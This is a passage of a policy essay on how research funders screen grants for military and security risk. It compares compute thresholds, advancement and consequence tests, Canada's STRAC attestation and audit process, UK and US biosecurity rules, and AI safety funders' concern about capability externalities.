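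Numerical thresholds also become outdated, in different ways. As chips get faster, a fixed performance threshold gradually covers more ordinary equipment, while a fixed computation threshold misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient. The Treasury must periodically assess whether its AI thresholds still address the threat, and the Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology requires it. But changing a legal threshold takes time. The COINS Act, an American law of December 2025, requires new investment rules that also cover areas such as high-performance computing. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, the Treasury has until about March 2027 to issue them. The existing rules, with thresholds from 2024, remain in force until then.

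A more basic problem for grant screening is that good ideas can take very little computation to test. Suppose a university team is looking for a way to train language models with half the usual effort, and tests its ideas on a small model with 100 million parameters, using 2 billion tokens each time. By the same estimate as before, each test takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and 20 tests take 2.4 × 10¹⁹. That is about 1/4,000 of the 10²³ operations at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose.

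If the method also works on large models, a company could use 8 × 10²⁴ operations to build a model that would previously have needed 1.6 × 10²⁵. That model would no longer cross the 10²⁵ line, so a discovery that itself fell below one threshold would have made another less effective. Better prompts and tools can also raise a finished model's abilities without further training. A funder could reasonably use computation to identify the few very large training projects, but somebody would have to read the proposal to find the team with the efficient method.

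## When the danger lies in applying what already exists

An advancement test catches the team with the efficient training method, which is easy to overlook because its work costs little. The test deliberately excludes people who find new uses for existing technology, and armies have often gained a great deal that way. Those gains are the strongest objection to exempting mere use, as Canada does for technology already ubiquitous in research.

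### Why adoption can matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. According to Wellisz's review, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding argues that countries overtake others by spreading these technologies across many sectors, not by dominating a few leading industries.

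In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) had earlier applied this idea to armed forces. Over decades, electricity changed armies and navies through many separate uses, including radio, searchlights and submarine propulsion, and made the factories that supplied them more productive. The Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but Russia had too little electrical industry to benefit fully from electrification. Its electricity output per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

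Michael Horowitz, who studies military innovation, gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 and expected its aircraft to act as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. An advancement test would have flagged the British shipbuilders, but it might well have exempted the Japanese and American officers who worked out this new use.

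Horowitz argues that new technology helps only those who can adopt it. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, FPRI's summary of his book, a country needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He still thinks this applies to AI. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the US government is slow to use them, and that China may reach them later but adopt them faster.

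It's less clear what a grant screener should do about this. If military adoption depends on budgets, industry and organisation, a single university grant contributes little to it, whether the project advances a technology or only uses one.

A university can contribute skilled people. Ding and Dafoe stress that a general-purpose technology spreads when many engineers learn to work with it, not just a few at the frontier. A researcher from a foreign military institute could spend two years on an exempt Canadian project, learning to adapt public AI models to messy data and keep them running. If Ding is right, the researcher may take home skills that are more useful than a new theorem.

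Horowitz also considered the possibility that the most important military uses of AI might have no close civilian equivalent, so that armies would have to develop them through their own research. That would weaken the objection, because a foreign army would learn less from civilian projects that use AI.

### Hobby drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that an army can make weapons from existing commercial products. NPR (2023) reported that Ukrainian forces had acquired large numbers of commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI and modified them to carry grenades and other small explosives. DJI said it had long prohibited sales for combat use, but that people could buy its products off the shelf in other countries and take them to Ukraine and Russia.

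The drones' civilian origin was part of their appeal. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, explains that armies can buy and replace commercial drones without going through slow procurement systems. Soldiers need little training to fly them and can easily add parts.

Drones have since become central to the war. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, estimates that they cause 70–80% of Russian casualties and reports that they have forced both sides to pull tanks and artillery several kilometres back from the front. The Australian Army Research Centre gives a similar figure for casualties and attributes 60–70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to small drones. These figures include drones that Ukraine designed for war, so they don't measure the effect of hobby drones alone.

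Ukraine also had to reorganise its forces, much as Horowitz's theory would predict. Its brigades began forming unmanned units in early 2023, and OSW attributes part of the drones' success to a much shorter chain of command.

Using existing drone technology then led Ukraine to advance it. According to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), the country has moved since 2022 from off-the-shelf components to its own military-grade communications, navigation and autonomy, and can now make 10 million drones a year. Army Technology (2026) estimates its actual output in 2025 at four to five million. An advancement test would catch research on a new navigation system that works when the enemy jams satellite signals, but it would have exempted the first use of a camera drone to carry a grenade. Without that early use, Ukraine would have had less reason to fund further development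 of the technology.

Soldiers who attached grenades to drones didn't apply for a research grant to do it, so no grant screener could have stopped them. The example shows that using existing technology can be militarily important, but it doesn't show that funders can do much about it.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The second example is closer to university research. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets people download, into a system called ChatBIT, meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

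Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised, but Meta had no practical way to prevent it once the model was public. Reuters couldn't establish whether the Chinese army had put ChatBIT into service, so the paper is evidence of an attempt at military use, not of a military advantage.

The researchers reportedly trained ChatBIT on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record was 500 tokens long, which is a guess, one pass through them would be 50 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, or 40,000 times as many. The adaptation was therefore probably far below the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models.

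An advancement test might not catch a project like ChatBIT either. Adapting a language model to one's own documents is routine work for a competent professional, and specialists would learn little from a system that answers questions about military records. A purpose test would catch ChatBIT at once. But if the same researchers had first practised on hospital records at a university abroad, that project could have passed both tests.

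### Better results without a better model

So far it has been possible to tell use from advancement, even where the distinction led to the wrong answer. In AI the two also overlap, because people can make a finished model much more capable by changing the system around it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure this. They looked at five ways to improve a model after its initial training:

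- giving it tools, such as a calculator or a web browser
- writing better prompts
- building a *scaffold*, a program that organises the model's steps and passes information between copies of it
- generating many answers and choosing the best
- fine-tuning it on better data

To compare these, they used the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C performs as well with a tool as a model trained with a larger amount C′ performs without it. The gain is C′ divided by C. If the first model took 10²⁴ operations to train and the second took 5 × 10²⁴, the tool improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would.

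Most of the methods surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, while teaching Toolformer to use the tools added about 0.1% to its training computation.

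Some methods shifted computation from training to use. On school mathematics problems, a small model that generated 100 answers and rated each one beat a model that had taken 26 times as much computation to train. But the small model needed about 200 times as much computation per question as it would have without the method.

The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. Many of the gains were narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. One estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, one of the results they considered implausibly high. The measure is also meaningless for tasks a model can't do at all without help, such as operating laboratory equipment.

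The effect persists in models several generations newer. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five recent models with three scaffolds each on the same general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. With Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points above the worst on the harder tasks, excluding runs affected by a software fault, or 14 points if those runs count as failures. With GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the differences.

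A good scaffold can make up for a smaller model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. Applicants may therefore not know what their scaffold will look like when they write a proposal, because another model will design it.

There is also evidence that elaborate scaffolds matter less as models improve. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks, depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of code comes within one percentage point of the top score.

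In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested this on machine-learning engineering. By far the largest improvement came from letting a model read and write files and run its own code. Adding search strategies or teams of agents brought no significant further gain. Their simple system matched or beat four elaborate ones with every leading model they tried, though one elaborate system had a higher average score with a smaller model.

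This is a problem for an advancement test, because the novelty of a step was a poor guide to how much it added to what the system could do. Putting the model in an ordinary coding environment, as thousands of programmers do every day, helped most. The more inventive scaffolds, which a reviewer might well count as advances in AI, added little.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that most systems built on leading models don't advance the frontier of what AI can do, but a few do. Their main example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Under the British tax rule on combinations, a project like that could be an advance even though every component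 was standard. A funder that asks only whether the team will improve the model would miss that advance.

### Asking about harm instead

Life-science funders have long used consequence tests, which look at foreseeable harm and not at novelty.

In Britain, this goes back to *Managing risks of research misuse* (2015), a joint statement by two public research councils, BBSRC and MRC, and a large medical charity, the Wellcome Trust. The councils revised it without Wellcome in October 2025, according to the University of Nottingham's *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes*. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* cites developments in AI, machine learning and engineering biology as reasons for the revision.

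The statement now belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes both councils. As updated in June 2026, UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* applies to all the biological and biomedical work it funds. It covers research that aims to do good but someone could use for harm, or that could cause harm by accident.

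Several of its examples would count as mere use in Canada. One is the use of AI and other predictive technologies in research relevant to pathogens or toxins. This includes computational design work on traits that make an organism cause disease, and experiments that an AI system designs without human intervention. Another is unrestricted access to predictive and computational tools that may enable risky research. A team that does no risky biology itself may still have to consider who will download a tool it publishes.

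The seabird team could come under the statement too. Suppose it finds dead guillemots below the cliffs and wants to isolate whatever killed them. The team would use routine laboratory methods and has no interest in improving them. But UKRI's examples include isolating unknown microorganisms from wild animals if they might infect people, so the team would have to describe the risk in its application.

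Applicants must weigh the risks against the benefits while designing the project, and consider whether a safer method would answer the same question. UKRI expects them to think about "scenarios beyond intended applications", which goes further than the Canadian government's advice to consider intended use and possible outcomes. Reviewers then comment on whether the work is justified and whether the applicants have adequately addressed the risks. UKRI can ask for more expert advice, require a formal risk assessment or attach conditions to the grant. The team must report any increase in risk during the project.

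UKRI promises that declaring a risk won't count against applicants in the funding decision as long as the team has suitable safeguards, which gives them a reason to be frank. Under the STRAC Policy, by contrast, an applicant who answers yes may lose a colleague.

Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* defines misuse as any work that could "enable, facilitate, or accelerate" harmful uses of biological knowledge or tools. The word "accelerate" matters because work can speed up a harmful project without making anything newly possible. Wellcome also pays some compliance costs, such as training and, where an institution has no suitable staff, someone to manage the risks.

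### Three steps for funders

Funders don't have enough staff to question every biologist about every conceivable harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, has published a procedure meant to keep the workload manageable. Its *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* applies only to proposals that reviewers have already shortlisted on merit.

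The first step is a *rapid screening*. The funder asks whether the project involves a pathogen known to be able to cause an epidemic, a change to a biological agent that could make it more harmful on a large scale, or an agent whose risk to the population is unknown. If none of these applies, the project needs only the ordinary checks. NTI's *Risky Business*, a plain-language introduction, says this step takes minutes.

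Projects that raise a concern go on to a *detailed assessment* of the likelihood and severity of large-scale harm. To continue, the applicants and funder must show that the team will work safely and responsibly, that it has reduced the remaining risk, that the public will benefit substantially in the near term, and that no safer research could achieve the same public-health ends. The guidance also includes the question of whether the funder could get a comparable benefit by spending the money elsewhere, such as on vaccine development.

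In the last step, *risk mitigation*, the funder checks the laboratory's safety arrangements, its security plan and its plan for handling sensitive results before publication. It also checks that the researchers will pause and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. If the team can't control a critical risk, the work shouldn't go ahead.

This is a considerable improvement on 2018, when NTI complained that funders had no specific requirements for recognising and reducing biological risks. But the procedure has a large gap on AI. Its first question is whether the project takes place entirely on a computer. If it does, funders have to use other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its own. The guidance also leaves out AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, for which NTI promises a separate framework.

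The gap exists partly because nobody has a short list of what to look for in software. NTI can make the first step quick because it can name pathogens and kinds of experiment that deserve attention. A general language model, by contrast, might help with thousands of harmful tasks, most of them only slightly, and a funder can't tell from the model's name which ones matter.

### American policy since May 2025

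The United States has moved from managing dangerous biological research to prohibiting some of it. President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties that could make it more harmful. He gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on dual-use biology, but the replacement took more than a year and came out in July 2026.

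The new American policy is also a consequence test, but UKRI will fund risky work with safeguards, whereas the American government won't fund any work that meets its definition. A prohibition is easier to understand and harder to negotiate away, which makes sense if the worst outcome is a pandemic. But it also gives an applicant whose work nearly meets the definition a strong reason to describe it as safe, so the American policy depends more on somebody else checking the applicant's answer.

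### The argument from availability

People who favour an advancement test reasonably argue that refusing one grant to use an already available tool changes very little. The Chinese researchers could download Llama without asking a funder, and Ukrainian soldiers could buy drones in a shop. Both examples can also support an advancement test, because the last good chance to control either technology came before its maker released it.

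A consequence test also takes more time. Suppose a funder shortlists 600 projects and spends ten minutes on each. This initial screening takes 100 hours, which is manageable. If 5% of the projects then need a detailed assessment, at three working days each, that adds 90 days of expert time. In AI the share could be far higher, because so many projects could conceivably help someone do harm.

The test also invites speculation. An imaginative reviewer can find a sinister use for almost any software, while an applicant with less imagination may find none. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential. A funder could therefore burden the applicants who think hardest about risk and approve with little scrutiny those who don't think about it. Under an advancement test, researchers at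 least answer questions about their own field, which they know better than the plans of criminals or foreign armies.

This reply holds when the tool is easy to get, the project adds nothing scarce to it, and the people who might misuse it could do the same work themselves. The seabird count meets all three conditions, as does a project that fine-tunes a public language model on published court judgments. A foreign army could get anything either project offers with a download and a few competent programmers.

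A project that uses only existing technology can still add danger when it supplies something that isn't publicly available. Goemans and colleagues use the term *asset gain* for combining a model with restricted data, expertise or equipment. ChatBIT was an attempt at this, combining Llama, which anyone could get, with military records that the public couldn't. A civilian project can do the same. Suppose an electricity company gives a university team confidential plans of its network, and the team adapts a public model to find the points where a fault would cut off the most homes. The team wants to help the company make repairs, and its work doesn't improve AI, but a saboteur who stole the finished system could use it to find targets that no publicly available model would reveal.

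The reply is also weak when the difficult part is putting available pieces together. Goemans and colleagues note that the recipe for a scaffold spreads freely once people know it. Refusing a grant to someone who wants to use a published recipe therefore achieves little, so a funder has reason to look closely before publication, when it may have its only chance to act. A combination that a competent professional might call routine could still save months of work for a small group without one.

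Sometimes the harm comes directly from the project. If a team asks for money to run downloaded facial recognition software on a protest march, the funder would be paying for the surveillance. The grant isn't justified just because the police could buy the same software elsewhere. They would need their own budget and perhaps a court's permission, and the people on the march would have a better chance of objecting.

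A funder can make a consequence test less speculative by asking what someone could do after the project that they can't readily do now. This lets the funder weigh the argument from availability without treating it as a general exemption. The seabird team can answer "nothing" and explain why in a sentence, while the electricity team would have to describe its confidential plans. But a large army, a criminal gang and a lone student can readily do very different things, so the funder has to decide which "someone" it is worried about before the applicant can give a useful answer.

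## Who classifies a project, and how errors are found

A funder learns about details such as the electricity company's confidential plans only if the applicant mentions them. The result of any screening question depends on who answers it and who checks the answer. Under Canada's STRAC Policy, the applicant answers, and for most grants the official process includes no federal check of the answer until after the award.

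### The applicant's answer

The question is in the online grant system, on a page that only the lead applicant can open. The lead applicant answers yes or no for the whole team, and NSERC's description of the page does not mention a space for explaining the answer.

If the answer is yes, each researcher with a named role fills in a one-page form, the Government of Canada's *Attestation for Research Aiming to Advance Sensitive Technology Research Areas* (2024). They attest that, to the best of their knowledge, they have no current tie to a named organisation. Nobody can sign for a colleague. The lead applicant merges the forms into one file and uploads it. The form covers only people's ties, so it doesn't help officials judge whether the research advances a technology.

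Not everyone on the team signs a form. The health agency doesn't require forms from collaborators, though the other two agencies do. Students and research staff without a named role don't sign either, even though the ban on ties applies to them. The grant holder is supposed to tell them about the ban before they start work. Checking the forms later can't reveal ties held by people who never filled in a form.

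### What the university checks

The application then goes to the university's grants office. NSERC expects the office to check that every required form is there, but not that the forms are accurate. If the applicant has answered "no", the office has no forms to check.

Some universities do more. According to *Progress on UCalgary Research Security Project Objectives*, the University of Calgary's compliance team set up a STRAC review for all grant applications and reviewed 622 in the policy's first year. The university does not report how often applicants had misclassified their projects.

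Calgary had about $1.26 million in research security funding for 2024–25. Smaller universities have much less, because the federal government calculates this money as a percentage of each institution's eligible research funding above $2 million. The University of British Columbia's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report* (2025) summarises a meeting the university hosted a year after the policy began. Participants said research security staff at smaller institutions often have several other responsibilities. The organisers worked from handwritten notes and didn't name speakers, so the report is better evidence of what people in the field believe than of how common a problem is.

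An applicant at Calgary may therefore get a second opinion on a doubtful "no", while an applicant at a small university may have only the government to ask.

### Random checks and tips

The agencies check small random samples of funded grants twice a year. They select grants by identification number, without using personal information, and sample each funding programme in proportion to the number of grants it awards. One check covers the applicant's yes-or-no answer, and another covers the attestation forms.

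| Who checks | When | What they check | Can they find a wrong "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University grants office | Before the application goes in | Whether all the required forms are there | Only if it chooses to review the project itself |
| Granting agency, with outside experts where needed | After the award | Whether a sample of applicants classified their projects correctly | Yes, if the grant is in the sample |
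| Public Safety Canada | Usually after the award | Whether a sample of attestation forms is accurate | No, because a "no" produces no forms |

For an ordinary grant, Public Safety Canada receives the grant's title and abstract, along with each signatory's name, main affiliation and the date of the form, but not the whole application. It can ask other departments for help, and it tells the agency if it finds a possible breach.

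Agencies refer some research partnerships for a national security review. Public Safety Canada then receives all the relevant documents and usually checks any attestation forms before the funding decision, so an official could notice a misclassified project. Otherwise, a wrong "no" is found only through the random check or a tip, unless the applicant or the university corrects it.

The Government of Canada describes the samples as small but gives no figure in its FAQ. Suppose an agency funds 1,000 grants in six months, 50 applicants wrongly answer "no", and experts check 20 grants. On average they will find one of the 50 errors, and more than a third of the time they will find none. If only one of those 50 teams includes somebody with a tie to a named institute, the check has a 2% chance of finding the team the policy is meant to stop.

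A random sample is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often applicants make mistakes, especially over several years, but a poor way to catch the few mistakes that matter. The agencies could find more errors by checking more of the grants in fields where projects are hard to classify. If 200 of the 1,000 grants involved machine learning and contained 40 of the 50 errors, 20 checks among those 200 would find about four errors.

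This would still involve no names or nationalities. But according to the UBC report, engineering and computer science groups receive many applications from students in China and Iran, so the extra checks would affect some communities more than others, a problem the present method avoids.

Officials can also suspect a tie that no longer exists. A named university may leave a former employee on its website for years, so the government advises researchers to keep their resignation letters.

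### What happens after a wrong answer

If the experts decide that a project advances a listed technology, the agency tells the applicant and may request the missing forms. A team with no ties can sign them and continue. If a team member has a tie, the agency works with the university to limit the damage to the research and the people employed on it.

This is fair to applicants who misread a vague definition. It also means a team with no ties risks little by answering "no" and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

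A dishonest attestation can lead to an allegation of misrepresentation under the agencies' rules on research conduct. The same rules cover misrepresentation elsewhere in an application, presumably including a deliberately false "no". The researcher's university holds an inquiry and, if necessary, appoints a committee to investigate. The researcher can respond to the allegation and appeal if the committee confirms a breach.

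The agency then chooses a penalty according to how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional, and what effect it had. NSERC lists these possibilities:

- a letter of awareness
- withholding payments or ending the grant
- repayment of money
- a ban on federal research funding, either for a set period or permanently

It would be hard to prove that someone lied about whether a project advances a technology, since the published definition often supports either answer. An undisclosed job at a named institute is much easier to prove. The university investigating a breach also has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the grant if it finds one.

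The agencies normally share their decisions only with the researcher's university. This protects people's reputations, but it also prevents applicants from learning from earlier cases. In tax law, by contrast, a company with a software project can read why Get Onbord won and Beer Express lost. The agencies could publish short, anonymous summaries of the hard cases from their random checks, with the experts' reasons.

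### The published results

The most recent federal figures are in the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* for 2023–2024. They cover the separate guidelines for research partnerships because the STRAC Policy wasn't yet in force.

| Outcome | July 2021 to March 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 1,030 | 700 |
| Refused because of security risks | 32 | 4 |
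| Rejected on scientific merit | 567 | 364 |
| Returned for administrative reasons | 110 | 72 |
| Total applications | 1,739 | 1,140 |

In the second period, the funders referred 24 of the 1,140 applications to Public Safety Canada. The department found that four posed risks nobody could adequately reduce, and the funders refused those. It was satisfied with the applicants' own precautions in seven cases and wanted more in the other 13. Nine of those 13 received funding, and the other four failed merit review.

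Security refusals fell from 1.8% of applications to 0.4%. At the UBC conference, agency officials described a drop in the riskiest proposals and better plans for reducing risk. These changes may be the main reason, but the rate would also fall if researchers gave up harmless partnerships because they expected trouble, and some may have done so.

Applicants' accuracy in judging their own projects is more worrying for the STRAC Policy. About 65% accurately identified the risks, up from 47% in the earlier period. The rest got them wrong even though the form takes applicants through a series of questions. Applicants may be better at deciding whether a project advances a listed technology, which is a different task. But the policy depends even more on their judgement, because most applicants who answer "no" never have to explain why.

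The government promised to publish the STRAC Policy's first results in its 2024–2025 annual report, due in late fall 2025. In late July 2026, more than two years after the policy came into force, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's official list of annual reports still ended with 2023–2024. The series therefore did not yet show how many applicants had answered yes, or how many had wrongly answered no.

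The report may contain little about errors when it appears. It is meant to cover the year to March 2025, but agency officials told the UBC conference in June 2025 that they would begin validating attestation forms in the second half of that year.

### When the funder does the classifying

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) takes on more of this work itself. In June 2024, it announced a review process called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). Under that design, NSF considers researchers' current appointments, any failure to disclose required information, and the foreseeable national security uses of the research. It planned to start with quantum research and extend the review to other important technologies in stages.

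NSF had first asked JASON, a panel of scientists, for advice. Taylor (2024), in *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls*, reports that JASON opposed controls on whole fields of fundamental research and proposed managing the risks project by project. JASON also advised NSF to consider how sensitive a project's possible applications are and how mature the technology is. TRUST therefore resembles a consequence test more than it resembles Canada's advancement test.

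Suppose the image-recognition team applied in both countries and convinced itself that its method was routine. In Canada it would tick "no", and Public Safety Canada would probably never hear of the project. In the United States, if TRUST covered the field, the team's opinion would matter less because NSF would judge the possible military uses itself. NSF could also compare similar projects and treat them alike, which is difficult when thousands of applicants each interpret the definition on their own.

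But NSF's staff know less about a project than the team does, and reviewing every proposal takes time. According to Canada's own figures, NSERC made 74% of its partnership grant decisions on time when no national security review was necessary, but only 14% when one was. Most of these reviews took place after merit review and took another ten weeks, which NSERC's targets didn't include. The agency planned to change its targets, which will make the statistics more realistic but won't shorten applicants' wait.

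A funder that classifies projects itself should also tell applicants why it refused them, so that they can correct a mistake or choose a safer partner next time. Ontario's government runs its own security checks on provincial research grants. According to the UBC report, it at first rejected proposals without telling applicants why, and later began to disclose the risks it had found.

The American approach also depends on honest applicants. One case discussed at the UBC conference concerned an engineer at an American university whom a court found guilty of 36 counts of false grant disclosures. The engineer had belonged to a Chinese government recruitment programme, and the university had to work with the FBI to understand how it had missed this. NSF could have classified the engineer's research correctly without learning of this tie.

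### Too much caution and too little

Applicants can err in both directions. Some may answer "no" to avoid filling in the forms and getting approval whenever somebody joins in a named role. A team that wants to keep a member with a tie has a much stronger reason to answer "no". The incentive is reversed in tax claims, where companies gain by claiming an advance. Nobody has published an estimate of how many applicants err in either direction.

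Other applicants answer "yes" when they don't need to, which the official advice to lean towards caution encourages. The government also offers that advice, along with help on individual cases, in response to doubts about the vague wording. But a cautious answer may harm a junior colleague with a relevant tie rather than the lead applicant who gives it.

At the UBC conference, three researchers in sensitive fields described a "chilling effect" on hiring. Some of their colleagues avoid anyone who graduated from a named university, although the policy doesn't apply to past ties. Others avoid China altogether, or wrongly assume they can't work with a named organisation on any subject. The damage may be worst for early-career academics, who need students quickly and are still building their networks. Some researchers try to guess which institutions the government will list next.

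Agency officials at the same conference disagreed, saying that researchers had become less inclined to avoid risk and better at managing it. Both accounts could be true, because officials see the applications they receive, while a professor sees when a student isn't hired.

The federal government expected this problem in a May 2023 briefing, more than seven months before it published its two lists. The briefing mentioned "strong concern about a chill within the research community" and a risk that ethnic communities might be targeted, and it recommended well-considered messaging to reduce that risk. Canadian Press obtained the briefing, and FIPA, a privacy and freedom-of-information group in British Columbia, republished the story.

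In its FAQ, the government replies that the policy doesn't target any group of people or country. It calls excluding someone because of their ethnicity or country of origin discriminatory and unacceptable, and adds that doing so doesn't make a project any safer. It also tells universities not to use the list of named organisations to decide which students to admit.

These are good rules, but a professor who ignores a job application from Tehran doesn't have to explain why to a granting agency. The government's statistics don't show whether this happens. Under the partnership guidelines, the success rate in NSERC's main programme rose from 59% to 70% for applicants who identified as members of a visible minority, Canada's official term for people who are neither white nor Indigenous. The government takes this as a sign that the guidelines had no discernible effect on diversity, but the category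 is much broader than people of Chinese or Iranian origin, and the figure leaves out anyone who never joined a team. A better measure would be whether groups that answer "yes" begin to hire fewer graduates from the listed countries than similar groups that answer "no".

The other main complaint is the workload. The government has kept the attestation form short, budgeted $25 million a year for universities' research security and set up a centre with regional advisers. Conference participants replied that this sum hadn't grown while the requirements had. Provinces have also added their own rules. Ontario gives institutions no extra funding to meet its requirements, but can withhold money from those that don't comply.

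### What the expert panel recommended

In October 2025 a panel convened by the Council of Canadian Academies published a study of how to identify and protect sensitive research, commissioned by Canada's defence research and public health agencies. *Balancing Research Security and Open Science* treats sensitivity as a spectrum, on which only some sensitive research is "of concern" and needs extra safeguards. A project's position on the spectrum can change as the work proceeds.

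The panel recommends combining lists, risk assessments and outside experts, because each can catch things the others miss. A risk assessment might cover how mature the technology is, whether the project uses large datasets, where the work takes place and who is involved from abroad. The STRAC Policy has a list, but it requires no broader risk assessment for ordinary grants, and outside experts may see a project only if it is in the random sample. The electricity team could truthfully answer that it was only using AI, but a risk assessment that covered its data would probably bring up the confidential plans.

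The panel also wants people to reassess projects throughout. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Identifying and Safeguarding Sensitive Research of Concern* (2025), a short guide to the study, advises them to check the lists again during the research, in case the government has added to them, and to ask specialists before publishing sensitive results. Under the STRAC Policy, by contrast, the lists in force on the day of the application apply until the grant ends. If the government listed a new institute next month, a member of an existing team could keep a post there for years. The fixed date protects teams from losing a colleague mid-project because of a rule that didn't exist when they applied. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the fixed date for people who already have ties and apply the new list to anyone who joins later.

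These recommendations rest more on expert judgement than on measured results. *Canada's approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence* (Lowey, 2025) quotes the panel's chair, Martha Crago: "We don't know what works for research security." The panel found little public research or evaluation of existing programmes, in Canada or elsewhere, and Crago suggested a special fund to pay for such work.

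The granting agencies could begin with their own random checks, in which experts review a sample of projects and compare their classifications with the applicants'. If two experts classified each project separately, the agencies would also learn how often specialists disagree. A high rate of disagreement would mean that the definition needs rewriting and that many of the applicants' "errors" are differences of opinion.

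## How AI safety funders judge and measure capability gains

Nearly every project that AI safety funders consider advances AI, because safety researchers usually try to prevent harm by changing AI systems or learning how they work. Some of these funders therefore ask whether a project will make AI more capable in general as a side effect of making it safer. They fear that AI is improving faster than people are learning to control it, so a grant that speeds it up could do harm even if the results never reach a hostile army or other adversary.

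### Capability externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for a rise in AI systems' general abilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. These abilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. In economics, an externality is an effect on people outside a deal, such as the smoke from a factory.

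Suppose two teams want an image recogniser to raise an alarm when an image is unlike its training photographs. One team adds a better alarm to an existing recogniser, and the other trains a larger recogniser.

| System | Ordinary photographs labelled correctly | Strange photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original recogniser | 70% | 60% |
| Original with a better alarm | 70% | 75% |
| Larger recogniser | 80% | 75% |

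Both teams improve safety by 15 points, but the second team's larger recogniser is also 10 points more accurate. If recognisers in general flag 1.5 points more strange photographs for every extra point of accuracy, the second team's safety gain is no more than we would expect from any recogniser that much more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection against accuracy for real image models. More accurate models tended to be better at detecting anomalies, but it was also possible to improve detection without simply raising accuracy.

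They consider the overall effect of greater capability uncertain, because a more intelligent system may avoid accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They therefore want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and the most cautious researchers to leave general capability alone. They propose that researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how it affects standard indicators of general capability, such as accuracy on a well-known set of images.

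This applies an older idea, *differential technology development*. People may not be able to stop a dangerous technology, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should speed up protective ones relative to dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks when they write that researchers can "differentially" improve safety.

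Canada's advancement test wouldn't distinguish between the two teams, because both aim to improve computer vision. The capability question does, but it doesn't depend on who is on the team, so a researcher with a post at a foreign military institute could work on the better alarm without changing the answer.

### The exclusion in the NSF call

NSF included a related rule in its February 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. NSF ran the programme with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The original call, NSF 23-562, is archived on the agency's website.

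NSF ruled out projects that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on "standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety. It gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric.

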